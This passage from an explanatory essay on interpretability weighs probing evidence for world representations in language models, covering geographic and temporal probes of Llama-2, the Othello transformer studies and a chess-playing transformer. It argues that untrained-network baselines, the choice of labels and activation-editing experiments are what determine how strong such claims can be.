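The Wikipedia vectors are also the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network's layers do. Each vector is already tied to a specific place, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name, so the vectors don't show that the layers contributed little. As Barenholtz acknowledges, they show that fixed associations are enough to predict coordinates well once the place is known.

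Barenholtz also held out whole continents, and every representation then did worse than predicting the average location. This counts against a map that extends to unseen regions, but the test is harsh. A probe trained without any places in the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes outside most of its training data, and the median longitude error there was more than 140 degrees for every representation. The language models did slightly better on time. With whole periods held out, $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe, Word2Vec and the Wikipedia vectors.

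The baselines support the claim that Llama-2-7B's layers make a place's coordinates much more accessible to a linear probe than its input embeddings do, mainly by making the place's country easier to identify. They don't establish that the model arranges countries on a map. Llama-2-7B was the largest model Barenholtz tested, so it's unclear whether the same is true of the 70-billion-parameter model or today's much larger ones.

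Gurnee and Tegmark also experimented on individual neurons to test whether the model uses the information. They found neurons whose activity tracked location or date. Fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted for the release of a song, a film and a book. Switching off one "space neuron" hurt the model's predictions most in passages about local climate, and switching off another hurt them mostly in sentences that called for the word "Europe". These effects suggest that the model uses information about regions and periods, but it could do so without precise coordinates.

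### Why move embeddings can't contain the board

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and a move flips any line of opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game begins.

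The embedding of the last move reveals where a disc has just gone. The average embedding of all the moves reveals which tiles are occupied, but it can't reliably reveal their colours because these depend on the order of play. Two short games illustrate the problem:

- C5, C4, E3, C6
- C5, C6, E3, C4

The Othello games C5, C4, E3, C6 and C5, C6, E3, C4 are both legal, and each player makes the same moves in both, Black at C5 and E3 and White at C4 and C6. But the centre tile D5 ends up black in the first game and white in the second. In the second game, White's move to C6 traps the disc on D5 against a white disc on E4 and flips it. In the first, Black has already turned E4 black by the time White plays C6, so D5 stays black. Averaged move embeddings without position vectors are identical for the two games, so any probe on them must be wrong about D5 in one. D5 has no token whose embedding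 could help, because the centre tiles are filled before the first move.

The location of Timbuktu can't be calculated from the letters of its name without prior knowledge, but training can store that knowledge in the embeddings. An Othello board, by contrast, can be worked out from the moves using a few rules. This takes computation across the whole sequence but no knowledge beyond the rules. When a probe recovers the locations of places, the strongest alternative explanation is therefore that the trained embeddings already contain them. For board games, it is that even an untrained network preserves the moves well enough for the probe to work out the board itself.

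### The Othello result against an untrained network

Li and colleagues ran that comparison. For each tile, a probe predicted whether it was empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers at the best layer of each network. One trained network learned from championship games and the other from 20 million games of random legal moves.

| Probe | Untrained | Championship games | Random legal games |
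|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| MLP | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

The probes' success on the untrained network probably comes mostly from detecting which tiles are occupied. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so the untrained network would have looked impressive against that baseline. Someone who knew exactly which tiles were occupied and guessed their colours would be wrong about half as often, or 23.5% of the time. Both probes do slightly worse than this on the untrained network, which suggests that they recovered little about colour from it.

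With the MLP probe, the untrained network's error rate was about 15 times that of the network trained on random legal games. The gap also counters the objection that the probe had learned Othello from its labels, because the same kind of probe, trained with the same labels, could not accurately recover the board from the untrained network.

The linear probes' error fell only from 26.7% to 20.4%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. Their linear probes recovered the board when they predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

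This helps because of the exclusive-or. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move, and let $t$ be 1 if that player is Black. The disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal, so a linear probe can't compute the disc's color from them even if the network encodes each perfectly. The gap between the trained and untrained networks was therefore small partly because of how the researchers had described the board. A near-tie is worth rechecking with different labels, since the network might encode the same facts that way.

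Plots of a probe's weights also need an untrained network as a baseline. Li and colleagues plotted the weights for all the tiles and joined the points for neighbouring tiles. The plots showed a fairly clear grid for the trained networks and a jumbled one for the untrained network. Some of the grid structure must come from the moves and the labels, since neighbouring tiles tend to have related contents.

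Editing the activations showed that the trained network uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On positions that legal play can't reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

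These results support the claim that training on moves made the colours of the discs accessible to a small MLP probe, which recovers little about them from the untrained network, and that the trained network uses this information to choose legal moves.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later replicated the Othello work on more architectures, training seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy at matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and consider this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work provided. An unsupervised method avoids the risk that a probe learns the board from its labels. But the jumbled grid from the untrained network is a reason to run untrained controls for claims about board layout as well.

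### Chess boards and player skill

Nanda and colleagues' linear probes worked poorly on an Othello network trained on games between people. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the network had been trained on too few games. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games. Each token was a single character of standard chess notation, so an input embedding held even less information than in Othello.

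A linear probe assigned each square to one of 13 classes (empty, or one of the six kinds of piece for either player). Karvonen also trained probes to distinguish games by weaker players (rated below 1550) from games by stronger ones (above 2050). The table gives accuracy at the best layer.

| Property | Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
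| Contents of a square | 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| Player skill | 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| Player skill | 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

An accuracy of 75% from an untrained network is easier to reach than it may seem, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game. A probe that could tell only how many moves had been played would often be right. Scores for individual pieces are more informative. In the untrained 16-layer network, F1 was 0.82 for empty squares but between 0.47 and 0.67 for the pieces. In the trained network, it was at least 0.98 for empty squares and every piece.

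Karvonen correctly argued that because the board isn't a linear function of the moves, an accurate linear probe must be reading something that the network computed. But random layers can also make non-linear functions accessible to a linear probe, so this argument alone doesn't show that training was responsible. The evidence for that comes from comparing trained and untrained networks. Probes on untrained networks made about 63 times as many mistakes as those on the trained network with 16 layers, and about 28 times as many with 8 layers.

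Karvonen also edited the chess network's activations, subtracting the probe's direction for a piece as if to remove it from the board, and checked whether the network's next moves were legal without that piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 41% to 92% in the larger model, but it also made other pieces less distinct to the probe. The results support as strong a claim about the contents of the board as those for Othello, and the claim holds for a linear probe and for games that people played.

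The claim about player skill is weaker. Training added about 20 points, but the untrained networks already reached 70%, and their scores rose in the deeper layers, which Karvonen found peculiar and left unexplained. One possibility is that successive random layers combine more and more clues from across the game. Skill may also show in choices that are easy to count, such as the opening moves. A classifier that counts short runs of moves would test this, and it might beat the untrained network. Without that test, the results support the claim that training makes skill more accessible than random layers do, but not the claim that the network infers skill from anything beyond which moves tend to occur together.

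Karvonen found that the network uses something related to skill. He took the difference between the larger model's average activations on games by strong players and on games by weak players. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that started from positions reached by 20 random moves. From the normal starting position, the same method raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.
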